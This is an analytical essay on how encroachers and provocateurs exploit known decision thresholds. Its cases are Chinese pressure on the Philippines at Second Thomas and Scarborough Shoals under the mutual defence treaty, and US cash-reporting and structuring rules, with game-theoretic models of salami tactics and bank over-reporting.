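# Exploiting a Known Threat Threshold: Salami Tactics, Staged Provocations, and Hidden or Random Thresholds

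## What a decision threshold is and the two ways to exploit it

A decision threshold is the level of evidence or harm at which a defender, the party watching for hostile behaviour, responds to it. Governments apply thresholds to a neighbour's ships, regulators to cash payments, and engineers to sensor readings that might mean sabotage. The defender can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert or response against a party that did nothing hostile, and a missed attack is hostile action that the defender lets pass.

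Anyone who knows where the threshold lies can try to cause one of these errors on purpose. An encroacher is a party that gains at the defender's expense and wants to avoid a response, so it keeps each action just below the threshold. A provocateur is a third party that wants the defender to respond against someone else, so it arranges enough evidence against an innocent party to cross the threshold. An obvious countermeasure is to keep the threshold secret or set it at random, so that neither knows where it lies.

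### Where a threshold comes from

A defender seldom knows for certain whether the other side is hostile. It has at best a probability, *p*. If it responds, it risks a false alarm, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. If it holds back, it risks a missed attack, and the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Responding is the cheaper course when

*p* > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

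Suppose a defender loses 1 from a false alarm and 4 from a missed attack. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20 per cent. A defender that is 30 per cent sure of hostility expects to lose 0.7 by responding and 1.2 by waiting, so it responds. At 10 per cent, it expects to lose 0.9 by responding and 0.4 by waiting, so it waits.

The same rule applies to software that sorts cases into two classes. The usual default, *Choosing Decision Thresholds* notes, is a threshold of 0.5. This is right only if both errors are equally harmful, an assumption the textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* calls "convenient and almost always wrong". A missed cancer, for example, does far more harm than another round of tests, so a doctor may do well to treat a result as positive at a probability much lower than 0.5. This example comes from *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the manual for the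 machine-learning library scikit-learn.

The formula assumes that a justified response does the defender no harm. For many defenders this is false, because even a justified war harms them. If responding to a real attack does harm *r*, the bottom of the fraction shrinks by *r*. With *r* at 3, the threshold in the example rises from 0.2 to 1/(1 + 4 − 3), or 0.5. With *r* at 4, the response does as much harm as the attack it would stop, so no amount of proof makes it worthwhile. A threshold can therefore concern the harm an attack does as well as the evidence for it. A defender may be certain about what the other side has just done and still find it too small to be worth a fight.

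### The encroacher

Salami tactics are repeated encroachments, each too small to trigger a response, that add up to a large gain. Suppose the defender loses 1 from each encroachment and 4 from responding. Judged on its own, no encroachment justifies a response, but twenty of them take 20 from the defender.

The slices are often faits accomplis, changes made without the other side's consent that it must then accept or act to reverse. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines the tactic in international politics as a series of limited faits accomplis through which a state expands while avoiding escalation. It also lists conditions that make the tactic attractive, including that the defender would lose a lot by retaliating, that reversal is unlikely, and that the expanding state can calm fears of further predation. The loss from retaliating is *r* in the formula. Fears of further predation matter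 because a defender who foresaw all twenty slices would weigh 20 against 4 and respond to the first one. The encroacher therefore depends on a defender who judges each step separately or believes each time that this step is the last.

The phrase "salami tactics", which the economist Thomas Schelling later used in writing about deterrence, comes from Hungary. The Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi used it in a speech of February 1952, *How we took over Hungary*, to describe how the Communists wore down the Smallholders' Party, which had won 56 per cent of the vote in 1945, by making it expel its members a few at a time. It is doubtful that Rákosi coined the phrase. Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces a dictionary entry that traces a Budapest saying, "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami", to *Time* magazine in June 1947. One English version of the speech has "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'",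 but the version in *Salami and Reparations* has "In those days this was called 'salami tactics'", which doesn't claim authorship. Kloss's *Salami strategy* credits an opposition politician, Zoltán Pfeiffer. There is also some doubt that events followed this pattern. According to the introduction to *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?* (1998), an extract from the historian Mark Mazower's book *Dark Continent*, Mazower thinks commentators imposed the pattern in hindsight on events that were muddled and opportunistic.

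Rákosi's speech describes the method clearly, even if he made the campaign sound more deliberate than it was. He said the Communists "measured possible reactions carefully" and opened with modest claims so that their opponents would not join forces. They first asked for government control of the banks, and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. In industry they began with the mines and went on to the big machine factories and foundries, in four or five phases over several years. This resembles probing, which means taking small actions to learn where the threshold lies from the reaction. Time's *Salami Tactics* noted one exception at the time, which was that the Communists insisted on the whole of the secret police from the start. Rákosi called that force a weapon in the struggle, and a party would want it early because whoever controls the police has much less to fear from a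 response.

### The provocateur

Provocateurs use staged signals, which are evidence of hostility that they manufacture or arrange. A staged signal may be a forgery, such as an invented order to attack, or a real attack carried out so that someone else is blamed. For example, a third party might shell a border post from the neighbour's side, leading the defender to strike the neighbour. That strike counts as a false alarm, even though the shells did real damage, because the neighbour had done nothing.

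The provocateur and the encroacher use the same piece of knowledge for opposite ends, and the difference comes down to who bears the response.

| | Encroacher | Provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the response | The encroacher | An innocent party |
| What it wants | No response | A response |
| How it uses a known threshold | Keeps each step just below it | Pushes the evidence about someone else just above it |
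| The defender's error | Missed attack | False alarm |

A harsher response deters an encroacher by giving it a stronger reason to stay away from the threshold. But it encourages a provocateur who remains hidden, because a staged signal is more useful when the response does more damage to the innocent party.

### Why a lower threshold helps one and hurts the other

A defender losing ground slice by slice will naturally consider lowering its threshold, but a provocateur could then trigger a response with a smaller provocation.

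Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its neighbour is hostile, which is odds of 1 to 19. A threshold of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, so to reach it the defender must see evidence that is 4.75 times as likely to come from a hostile neighbour as from an innocent one. An encroacher can avoid a response by keeping the evidence weaker than that, while a provocateur has to stage a signal at least that strong.

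If the defender judges a missed attack to be nine times as bad as a false alarm, instead of four times, the threshold falls to 0.1 and the figure of 4.75 falls to about 2.1. The encroacher must then be much more discreet, while the provocateur can succeed with a much less convincing fabrication. If the defender judges the two errors equally bad, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the figure to 19. Staging a provocation then becomes hard, and the encroacher can do much more without triggering a response.

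If the defender keeps the low threshold but becomes more sceptical of what it sees, an encroacher can still benefit. Suppose an incident occurs in 60 per cent of the months when the neighbour is hostile and in 5 per cent of the months when it is innocent. Starting from the same 5 per cent suspicion, a defender who sees such an incident should become about 39 per cent sure of hostility, well over a threshold of 0.2. Now suppose it learns that a provocateur stages identical incidents in a fifth of the months that would otherwise have been quiet. The two rates become 68 and 24 per cent, and the same incident should leave the defender only about 13 per cent sure. The defender is right to hold back, but a hostile neighbour can now cause the same incident and go unanswered because it might have been staged.

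Only better evidence lets a defender both miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms. The defender can do both at the same threshold if it finds a sign of hostility that hostile parties cannot easily hide and outsiders cannot easily fake. Moving the threshold without better evidence reduces one type of error but increases the other.

### Choices in designing a threshold

A defender must decide how high to set a threshold and how much to tell others about it. If the threshold is published, everyone knows the level, including innocent parties who want to stay well below it. A concealed threshold is fixed but undisclosed, so outsiders can look for it by probing. If there were a hundred possible levels and every reaction were clear, someone who halved the range each time would need at most seven tries. A real encroacher would seldom search this way, because each try that is too high triggers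 the response it wants to avoid. Starting low and increasing gradually is slower but safer.

A randomised threshold is one that the defender draws afresh for each decision or period, from odds that others may know. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30 per cent. An action that leaves the defender 15 per cent sure of hostility will bring a response one time in four, and an action that leaves it 25 per cent sure will do so three times in four. The encroacher and the provocateur can both calculate these odds, but neither can predict the next draw from earlier ones, even if they know the rule. A concealed threshold, by contrast, creates uncertainty only while it stays secret. Randomising also leads to some wrong decisions. If 20 per cent is the best threshold given what the defender stands to lose, some draws will make it respond when it should have waited,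 or wait when it should have responded.

The defender must also choose whether to test each step alone or keep a running total of losses. Someone who takes 1 a month never triggers a test for a single loss of 5, but reaches a running total of 5 in the fifth month. However, innocent parties accumulate totals too. A careless neighbour whose accidents cause losses of 0.2 a month reaches 5 after a little over two years. Defenders can let old incidents lapse to avoid this, but an encroacher who knows the period can then space its steps to suit. A running total may also help a provocateur, who can stage several minor incidents instead of one elaborate one.

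The defender should weigh the whole total if a response can undo the earlier slices, because all of it is then at stake. If those slices are gone for good, they are useful mainly as evidence that more will follow, and the defender should weigh the losses still to come.

The defender must also decide how to respond. If its only option is one large response, a false alarm does a lot of harm, which raises its threshold under the formula. A graded response lets it start with something milder. The defender in the earlier example has a full response that does 1 unit of harm if mistaken and prevents 4 if justified. Suppose it can also make a formal protest, which does 0.1 units of harm if mistaken and prevents 1 if justified. The protest is then worth making once the probability of hostility passes about 0.09, and the full response becomes the better choice at about 0.23. An encroacher therefore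 meets some resistance much earlier, though it may decide to tolerate it. A provocateur can trigger the protest with quite weak evidence, but to trigger the full response it must stage something strong enough to move the defender's estimate past 0.23.

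## The South China Sea and encroachment below a treaty's armed-attack line

Under the 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty between the United States and the Philippines, if either country suffers an armed attack in the Pacific, the other must act to meet the danger, in line with its own constitutional processes. Washington has long held that the treaty covers the Philippines' troops, government ships and aircraft, and that the South China Sea counts as part of the Pacific, as Oliquino notes in *US reaffirms ‘ironclad’ defense commitment to Philippines amid China tensions* (2026). This position makes clear which targets are covered, but not how much force makes an attack an armed one.

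In May 2024, Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. told a security conference in Singapore that the wilful killing of a Filipino would come very close to an act of war. Less than three weeks later, Chinese coast guards carrying knives and axes clashed with Philippine sailors at Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the Spratly Islands, and one sailor lost a thumb. Marcos said that the Chinese had acted deliberately but that this was not an armed attack, because nobody had fired a gun. Chinese commanders could conclude that their crews could block, ram or hose a Philippine boat without bringing in the United States, as long as nobody opened fire and no Filipino died.

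Many hostile acts fall below that line. AsiaOne's *Timeline* (2026) lists incidents between January 2025 and October 2026 in which Philippine officials accused Chinese forces of ramming boats, using water cannon, firing flares at an aircraft and pointing a warship's fire-control radar at a Philippine vessel. Some of these encounters injured people, but the list includes no gunfire at a Philippine crew and no Filipino deaths.

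### The grounded ship at Second Thomas Shoal

The Philippines deliberately ran an old landing ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, aground at Second Thomas Shoal in 1999, and navy personnel have lived aboard since then to hold the reef. China demands that Manila tow the ship away and keeps vessels around it. The garrison depends on supply boats for food, water and fresh crews, which makes the boats a natural target for pressure. In October 2023, Chinese ships blocked and collided with two Philippine vessels, and the United States repeated that it would defend its ally, as Gomez reported in *US warns it will defend Philippines after Chinese vessels incidents* (2023).

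In July 2024, a month after the clash with knives and axes, the two governments agreed on a provisional arrangement for resupply missions. Fifteen missions then went through without incident, according to a Philippine official cited in Venzon's *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024* (2026).

The supply runs stayed calm for two years, but a clash took place at the reef on 20 July 2026. According to the Philippine military's account in ABC News' *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor* (2026), a Chinese inflatable boat with eight people aboard approached and circled the Sierra Madre while its occupants took pictures. Filipino sailors in two rubber boats asked them to back away, and a Chinese coast guard member struck one of the sailors on the head with a wooden baton. A later count put the number of injured at two. Marcos summoned the Chinese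 ambassador. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the clash "escalatory" and said that such disputes needed careful handling because a US-China conflict would affect the whole world, according to ABC News' *China forces fire water cannon at Philippine ships in South China Sea* (2026). Neither the Philippines nor the United States invoked the treaty.

On 24 September, Chinese ships obstructed a supply mission, the first publicly known case since the 2024 arrangement. Nobody was hurt, but the supplies did not arrive. The argument afterwards was about whether Manila needed China's permission. Manila had insisted in July that the arrangement required none, as Interaksyon's *Philippines says China shoal deal needs no permission for resupply* (2026) records. Chinese experts said in Fan's *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao* (2026), which uses China's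 name for the reef, that Manila must report each delivery in advance and may proceed only if China agrees.

A delivery got through on 21 October. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026) said it went ahead "with approval from the Chinese side". It is unclear whether Manila had asked for approval. Salami tactics can gain a rule as well as territory, and if Manila did ask, or starts to act as though it must, China will have gained a veto over the garrison's resupply without touching the ship.

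### Buoys and water cannon at Scarborough Shoal

Scarborough Shoal lies farther north and has no Philippine garrison. China has effectively controlled it since 2012, when Philippine forces withdrew to end a long standoff, according to The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal*. Chinese coast guard cutters take turns on station there, and Filipino fishermen's access depends on the coast guard's current policy.

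China has since strengthened that control in small steps. In September 2025 it approved a national nature reserve at the shoal, and six days later its coast guard fired water cannon at Philippine ships nearby, injuring one person. From October 2025, the Philippine government spotted eight buoys, antennas and other structures around the atoll. The largest, a floating platform that looks improvised, appeared in the middle of the lagoon in late May 2026. The Philippines formally protested, and China replied that the platform was for research.

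China gave a similar explanation when it occupied Mischief Reef in 1995, describing the first structures as shelters for fishermen. The reef now has a runway, hangars, radar and missile capabilities. Robles (2026) reported in *‘Not a single inch’: Philippines vows to block structures at Scarborough Shoal* that Manila had promised to prevent a repetition, and that observers suspected China was following an "old playbook" in which scientific work prepares the way for a military presence.

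China kept up the pressure in the second half of 2026. On 24 July, Chinese ships fired water cannon at two Philippine fisheries vessels near Scarborough Shoal, and one ship came within seven metres of one of them. On 30 October, China's military announced combat readiness patrols around the shoal and called them a "necessary countermeasure", according to AsiaOne's *China conducts combat readiness patrols around disputed shoal in South China Sea* (2026). A month later, the Philippine armed forces dismissed China's claims of such patrols as disinformation, according to Villamente's *Philippines Rejects China's Claims of Scarborough Shoal Patrols as Disinformation* (2026). If the armed forces were right, China was asserting control by announcing patrols it had not carried out, which takes fewer resources than sending ships.

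The confrontation has also spread beyond the two shoals. On 5 December, the Chinese coast guard used a water cannon on a Philippine coast guard ship well to the north of both, east of Dongsha (the Pratas Islands).

### China's account

Beijing says that both shoals and the surrounding waters are Chinese and that its coast guard is enforcing the law there. On this view, a water cannon is a police measure against trespassers. The Philippine ship near Dongsha, for instance, had approached a Chinese research vessel despite repeated warnings, according to the coast guard statement in gCaptain's *China Fires Water Cannon At Philippine Vessel In South China Sea* (2026). China also reverses the roles in the July clash, saying that the two Philippine boats rammed a Chinese patrol vessel and that their crews attacked with paddles and long poles.

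Ynetnews' *Chinese coast guard hits Philippine sailor in South China Sea clash* (2026) reports both versions of the clash. The video shows Chinese personnel chasing the sailors and striking towards them, which supports Manila's account of the blows. However, the Philippine military chose what to release, so the footage is weaker evidence about who started the clash.

In 2016, an international tribunal in The Hague rejected the basis for China's claim to almost all of the South China Sea. China does not recognise the ruling. The tribunal did not decide who owns the rocks at Scarborough Shoal, so the ruling left that part of China's case untested.

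China says the Philippines is the encroacher. The Philippines grounded the Sierra Madre without China's consent and has now kept it there for more than 27 years, despite promising repeatedly, according to Xinhua, to remove it. The grounding was a successful fait accompli, whether or not one accepts China's claim to the reef.

Some Chinese commentary goes further and casts the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, as a provocateur. *Teodoro charges at China with a paper shield* (2026), an opinion article in Global Times, cites a letter in which Teodoro supposedly told a CIA official of a plan to create friction at Second Thomas Shoal while South-East Asian foreign ministers were meeting. The July clash came the day before their talks began in Manila. If the letter were genuine, the clash might have been a staged signal. But the Philippine defence department called the letter a fake,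 and the article concedes that nobody has verified it. The article's only other support for the letter is the weak argument that the plan resembles the way Teodoro behaves.

### Why small steps work

Thomas Schelling explained the basic method during the Cold War. The intruder starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" (quoted in Maass), then advances in steps so small that none calls for the response the defender has promised. If the intruder meets resistance, it can say the trespass was a mistake or unauthorised, and so learn something about the threshold without having to back down in public.

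Each unanswered step also makes the treaty promise less credible. *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson, 2016) cites Schelling's remark that such tactics make a commitment look "porous and infirm". If a treaty partner has ignored fifty water-cannon attacks, it will struggle to convince anyone that it will treat the next one differently.

A fait accompli also changes who has to start the fight. Jackson quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who called it "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". Now that China has put the platform in the lagoon at Scarborough, Manila would have to get past the cutters to remove it, and would look like the aggressor to anyone who had not followed the earlier steps.

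The political scientist James Fearon found that foresight may not be enough for a defender to escape this by resisting the first slice. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) sets out a game in which two states divide a territory. In each period, the first state imposes a new division, and the second accepts it or goes to war. Both states suffer losses in a war, and the loser is eliminated. The first state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so each unopposed gain improves its odds. Both states know all this from the start.

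Suppose, for example, that two states begin with half the territory each, and that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share. Holding the whole territory for a year is worth 1. Both states value each year at 90 per cent of the year before, so holding everything for ever is worth 10. War reduces the second state's payoff by 2. If it fights immediately, it has an even chance of gaining 10, so its expected payoff is 5 minus 2, or 3.

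Now the first state takes 2 per cent. If the second does not fight, it keeps its remaining 48 per cent for a year, worth 0.48, and can still fight next year on slightly worse terms, worth 0.9 × (4.8 − 2), or 2.52. The total is again 3, so it gains nothing by fighting now. If the first state had taken 3 per cent, the total would have been 2.90, and the second would have gone to war. So the first state takes exactly 2 per cent each year, and after ten years it holds 70 per cent without a war.

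In this special case, Fearon's equations give a slice of *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *c* is the defender's cost of war and *δ* is the weight both sides put on next year, here 0.9. The defender will tolerate a larger slice if its cost of war is higher, but the slices get smaller if both sides care more about the future. With *δ* at 0.95, the first state can take only half a per cent a year.

The defender in Fearon's model anticipates each encroachment and still gives way, because it could lose everything by fighting and can always put off that risk for another year by making a small concession. A defender whose response was certain to stop the encroachment would have a much stronger reason to act early.

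How much territory the encroacher takes depends on how much military strength comes with it. The concessions stop at a stable division if extra territory adds little strength, but the side that starts out weaker loses nearly everything if it adds a lot. War breaks out in the model when the odds of winning change abruptly rather than gradually, for example because holding one side of a mountain range or river gives a large advantage. The encroacher then cannot find a slice small enough for the other side to accept, and it cannot credibly promise to stop after taking the large one.

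A buoy at Scarborough barely affects the military balance, but a base like the one on Mischief Reef might shift it sharply. That would explain Manila's strong reaction to an improvised raft. The comparison with Fearon's model is loose, though. War in his model eliminates one of the states, which a war over a shoal is very unlikely to do, and his defender has no ally deciding separately whether to fight.

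### When to resist the first slice

Maass drops the assumption that the defender knows how much more its rival wants. In his model, the rival decides whether to attempt a fait accompli, and the defender then decides whether to accept it or retaliate with force, sanctions or other means. The defender should accept it if the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence it expects to save.

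Suppose that reversing a slice costs the defender 10, that each slice is worth 3, and that nine more may follow. Suppose also that resistance now would save everything. Taken alone, the first slice is not worth a fight. With the other nine, 30 is at stake. If *q* is the chance that the rest will follow, the defender should resist when

3 + 27*q* > 10,

which means when *q* is above about 0.26.

This is why an encroacher tries to look satisfied. It only needs to keep the defender's estimate of the chance that it has further ambitions below about one in four. Maass notes that such a state has good reason to present its actions as legitimate and its aims as limited, because this gives arguments to people in the rival government who favour acquiescence. A nature reserve and a research platform serve this purpose, as the fishermen's shelters did in 1995.

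The first slice is the riskiest for the encroacher. If the defender cannot recover what it has lost, it has less left to save after each slice, so it must be surer of the encroacher's intentions before a fight is worthwhile.

| Latest slice | Slices that may still follow | Chance of the rest above which resistance pays |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0.26 |
| Third | 7 | 0.33 |
| Fifth | 5 | 0.47 |
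| Seventh | 3 | 0.78 |
| Eighth | 2 | Never |

A defender learns about the encroacher's intentions from each slice, so its suspicion should grow too. But it may become certain only at the eighth slice, when it would lose 10 by fighting to save 9.

Reassurance, however, explains only part of what happens in the South China Sea. China openly claims nearly all of it, and a Philippine official who takes that claim seriously should put the chance of further slices far above 26 per cent. Manila's restraint is better explained by relaxing the assumption that resistance saves everything. If resistance had only an even chance of working, the threshold for resisting the first slice would rise from 26 to 63 per cent. If the chance were below one in three, the defender should never resist, even if it were certain that all nine slices would follow. Acting alone, the Philippines would have a much lower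 chance than that of expelling the Chinese coast guard from Scarborough.

It could do so only with American help, and Washington would value the slices differently. If each is worth 1 to the United States instead of 3, all ten are worth 10, no more than it would lose by reversing the first. That loss is probably much greater than 10, since it might include a war with China. An encroacher facing an alliance can therefore take slices that seriously harm the smaller ally, as long as they do little harm to the larger one.

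### Georgia and Florida

Maass cites the political scientist Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by coercive threat. The figure covers single large seizures as well as salami tactics, so it is stronger evidence about acting without consent than about acting gradually.

Maass lists five conditions for salami tactics: retaliation would be damaging, reversal is unlikely, the step itself demands little, the defender has little fear of further encroachment, and the encroacher expects further gains. Maass illustrates these with Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine and the American annexation of Florida two centuries earlier.

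Georgia fits the first two conditions well. In August 2008, after years of friction with Russia, it tried to retake the breakaway region of South Ossetia by force. Russia defeated it in five days and recognised South Ossetia and another region, Abkhazia, as independent. A fait accompli pushes the defender into starting the open fighting. Georgia did so, and an inquiry for the European Union later faulted it for that. Maass notes that border fences have since crept farther into Georgian territory. Moving a fence takes little effort, and no single stretch of it is worth another war. Western governments also calmed down quickly. The United States offered Russia a "reset" within a year, which suggests that they did not much fear further predation, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

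The American government let settlers seize part of Florida from Spain. In 1810 they overthrew the Spanish authorities at Baton Rouge, then in West Florida, and President James Madison annexed the area within weeks, claiming that the United States had already bought it with Louisiana. American troops took Mobile in 1813. General Andrew Jackson invaded in 1818 while pursuing Seminole fighters and captured Pensacola. The United States returned the town, but the invasion had shown that Spain could not defend Florida, and Spain ceded all of it in an 1819 treaty.

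Spain was fighting Napoleon at home when the United States began taking the Floridas piece by piece, and rebels across its American empire by the end, so it could hardly retaliate. The condition about fear fits less well, because the United States had been trying to obtain them for years and Spanish officials had little doubt that it wanted the rest. Spain gave way because it was weak, much as the Philippines has at Scarborough. A reassuring story seems most useful against a defender that could stop the encroachment.

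Both campaigns succeeded, which shows that the conditions can accompany successful expansion. A proper test would also need cases without those conditions, to see whether states then held back or failed.

### Making the encroacher take the escalating step

Maass advises the United States to make the potential aggressor decide whether to escalate, rather than let a fait accompli shift that decision to the defender. In practice, this means occupying the ground first, so that the other side has to use force against someone to take it.

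The Philippines left Scarborough Shoal in 2012, and China has controlled it since. At Second Thomas Shoal, the Philippines has a navy ship with sailors aboard, which China has not removed in 27 years despite having far more ships in the area. Removing it would mean boarding or towing a vessel that the United States considers clearly covered by the treaty. The shoals differ in other ways, and two cases cannot prove much, but this contrast is what we would expect from Maass's argument.

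The remedy is much less effective against pressure on the supplies. If China can control what reaches the ship, it does not have to attack it. A blockade puts the choice back on Manila, which must force its way through, ask permission or let the garrison run short. Delay also favors China because the ship is rusting.

Soldiers on an outpost can also act as a tripwire, because their deaths would draw in an ally. This makes Marcos's line harder to exploit than it looks. The line depends on a death, and a crew using batons and water cannon cannot be sure of avoiding one. Suppose that each violent encounter has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone. After fifty encounters, the chance of at least one death is about 40 per cent. The encroacher must weigh that risk, but so must Manila and Washington, because an accidental death could draw them into a war. Someone who wanted to provoke that war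 could also exploit the line, and would need only to kill one Filipino and make China look responsible.

Responses short of force would help against steps that are not worth a war. Jackson argues that if Washington can answer only with violence, it must either risk war over small stakes or do nothing. Manila already protests, summons ambassadors and publishes video. These measures make encroachment more embarrassing, but they have not removed the cutters or the platform from Scarborough.

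Teodoro tried to clarify the line in October 2026. According to the Global Times article, he said that removing the Sierra Madre would be an "act of war" and that boarding it could trigger the treaty, but that only the president and Congress could declare war. He was responding to an unverified media report that China was considering ten countermeasures against the Philippines. Of those the article names, only removing the ship would cross the line he drew. The others are blocking its supplies, sanctioning politicians, cutting oil and fertiliser deliveries, and restricting tourism.

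## Cash reports and merger notices just below a published legal line

The treaty between the United States and the Philippines does not specify how much force counts as an armed attack. Some American financial laws, by contrast, set thresholds in exact dollar amounts. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and companies must notify the government before a merger above a certain size. Because these figures are public and Congress raised the merger threshold sharply in 2001, economists can measure how people behave near a known threshold.

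### The $10,000 cash report

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Investigators can use it to see who is moving large amounts of cash, but it is not an accusation of wrongdoing. The $10,000 threshold dates from the early 1970s and would be roughly $80,000 today if it had kept up with prices.

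A drug dealer with $50,000 in cash can avoid the report by making five deposits of $10,000 on different days. Splitting transactions for this purpose is called structuring. It is a simple form of encroachment below a threshold, in which the government is the defender and banks monitor transactions on its behalf.

The law's most basic response to split transactions is to add up each day's cash. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, explains that the $10,000 line applies to a person's total cash in or total cash out at an institution during one business day, so three deposits of $4,000 on a Monday trigger a report. Because this published running total resets every night, someone who deposits $9,000 on each of 21 business days puts $189,000 into the bank without a cash report. Engineers who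 look for slow sabotage carry their running totals over from one reading to the next, so spreading the activity over time helps a saboteur much less.

Congress also made structuring a crime, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The offence covers cash transactions of any size, across any number of institutions and days, if their purpose is to evade the report. Deliberately staying below $10,000 to avoid a report is therefore no longer safe. Two shopkeepers can make identical deposits of $9,500, and only the one who chose the amount to avoid a report has broken the law. The threshold is now the strength of the evidence about a person's purpose, which is much harder to measure than a sum of money.

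Since 1996, banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports, which depend on judgment. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if, among other grounds, it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the reporting rules. The economist Előd Takáts notes in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) that regulators deliberately left suspicion vague so that launderers could not rely on simple rules to escape a report.

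For the customer, this is close to a concealed threshold. Customers also can't easily probe it, because the law forbids a bank to tell them that it has reported them. A launderer who tries $6,000 and then $8,000 isn't told whether either transaction was reported. The concealment isn't perfect, since a bank employee may know what the monitoring software flags, and a bank that starts asking questions or closes an account reveals something. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries* includes a joint statement that regulators issued in September 2026 on confidentiality when banks communicate with customers.

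### Why banks may report too much

A bank that decides which customers look suspicious may be fined if it fails to report a launderer, but loses only the time spent on the form if it reports an honest customer. Its threshold for reporting should therefore be very low. In Takáts's model, this can leave the government worse informed.

In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer and get an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer. The government sees the report but not how suspicious the bank was, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank only if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report.

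Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The bank flags 90 of the laundering transfers, along with 90 of the 900 legitimate ones. If it reports only these 180, half of the reported transfers are laundering, compared with about 1.2 per cent of the unreported ones.

In the model, the government's optimal effort on a transfer is proportional to the chance that the transfer is laundering. Suppose that at a 50 per cent chance, the government does enough work to uncover the truth half the time. It then catches about 45 of the 100 launderers, nearly all of them through reports. If the bank instead reports all 1,000 transfers, each reported transfer has only a 10 per cent chance of being laundering. The government puts proportionately less effort into each one and catches 10 launderers, the same number it would catch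 with no reports.

A large enough fine produces this result. The bank will report even a transfer it has not flagged when

*F* > *c* / (*q* × *I*),

where *F* is the fine, *c* is the cost of filing a report, *q* is the chance that an unflagged transfer is laundering, and *I* is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering. In the example, *q* and *I* are both about 1.2 per cent, so staying silent carries a risk of a fine of about one in 6,700. If a report costs $100, any fine above roughly $670,000 makes it cheaper to report everyone.

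Abolishing fines would not help, because the bank would have no reason to monitor anyone. If monitoring costs $2 a transfer, the fine must be at least about $18,000 for the bank to keep reporting carefully. Takáts suggests moderate fines, possibly with a fee for each report. A $100 fee would double the cost of a report in the example, and would therefore double the fine at which the bank starts reporting everyone. It would also make the bank pay for false alarms.

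Less intuitively, the model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when more is at stake, so a bank that misses a report is already more likely to be caught. Raising the fine as well can push the bank into reporting everything. Takáts argues that the United States made this mistake with the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001.

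### How many reports there are, and whether they help

American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and almost 21 million currency transaction reports in the 2023 fiscal year, by FinCEN's count. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found in 2018 that law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of suspicious activity reports at the median bank. The banks have an interest in a low figure, and they might not know if an investigator found a report useful years later. Still, a figure this low would be unlikely if most reports were useful to investigators.

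Takáts found that American fines and reports had risen while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after 2001. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) looked at Europe and the United States and found that reports had become more numerous and less informative in most countries, though not in the Netherlands. The Dutch exception suggests that a country can ask banks to use their judgment without getting many useless reports.

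Better evidence from Italy points the other way. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful information. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which fines help until they become excessive, but it means that a rise in reports does not by itself show that banks are crying wolf.

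Republican members of the US House of Representatives complained of a similar problem to FinCEN in June 2026. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), they said that compliance cost the financial sector an estimated $59 billion a year and that enforcement drove spending towards "liability mitigation rather than the identification of AML/CFT risk" (the risk of money laundering and terrorist financing).

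### Honest customers with deposits under $10,000

Many businesses deposit just under $10,000 for ordinary reasons. The owners of Schott's Supermarket in Fraser, Michigan, had insurance that covered cash losses only up to $10,000, so they deposited their cash before it reached that amount. In January 2013, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from the store's account on suspicion of structuring. Nobody had charged the owners with a crime. They went to court with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, and the IRS dropped the case later that year.

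In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring investigations and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. Since Congress changed the law in 2019, the IRS can seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

The defender's response hurt the store owners as much as its choice of threshold did. A pattern of deposits under $10,000 is a fair reason to look at someone's accounts, which does little harm if the person is innocent, but a poor reason to seize the money before looking. Even a report that leads to no action can be embarrassing. Takáts mentions the case of Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, who was embarrassed by a false report of money laundering.

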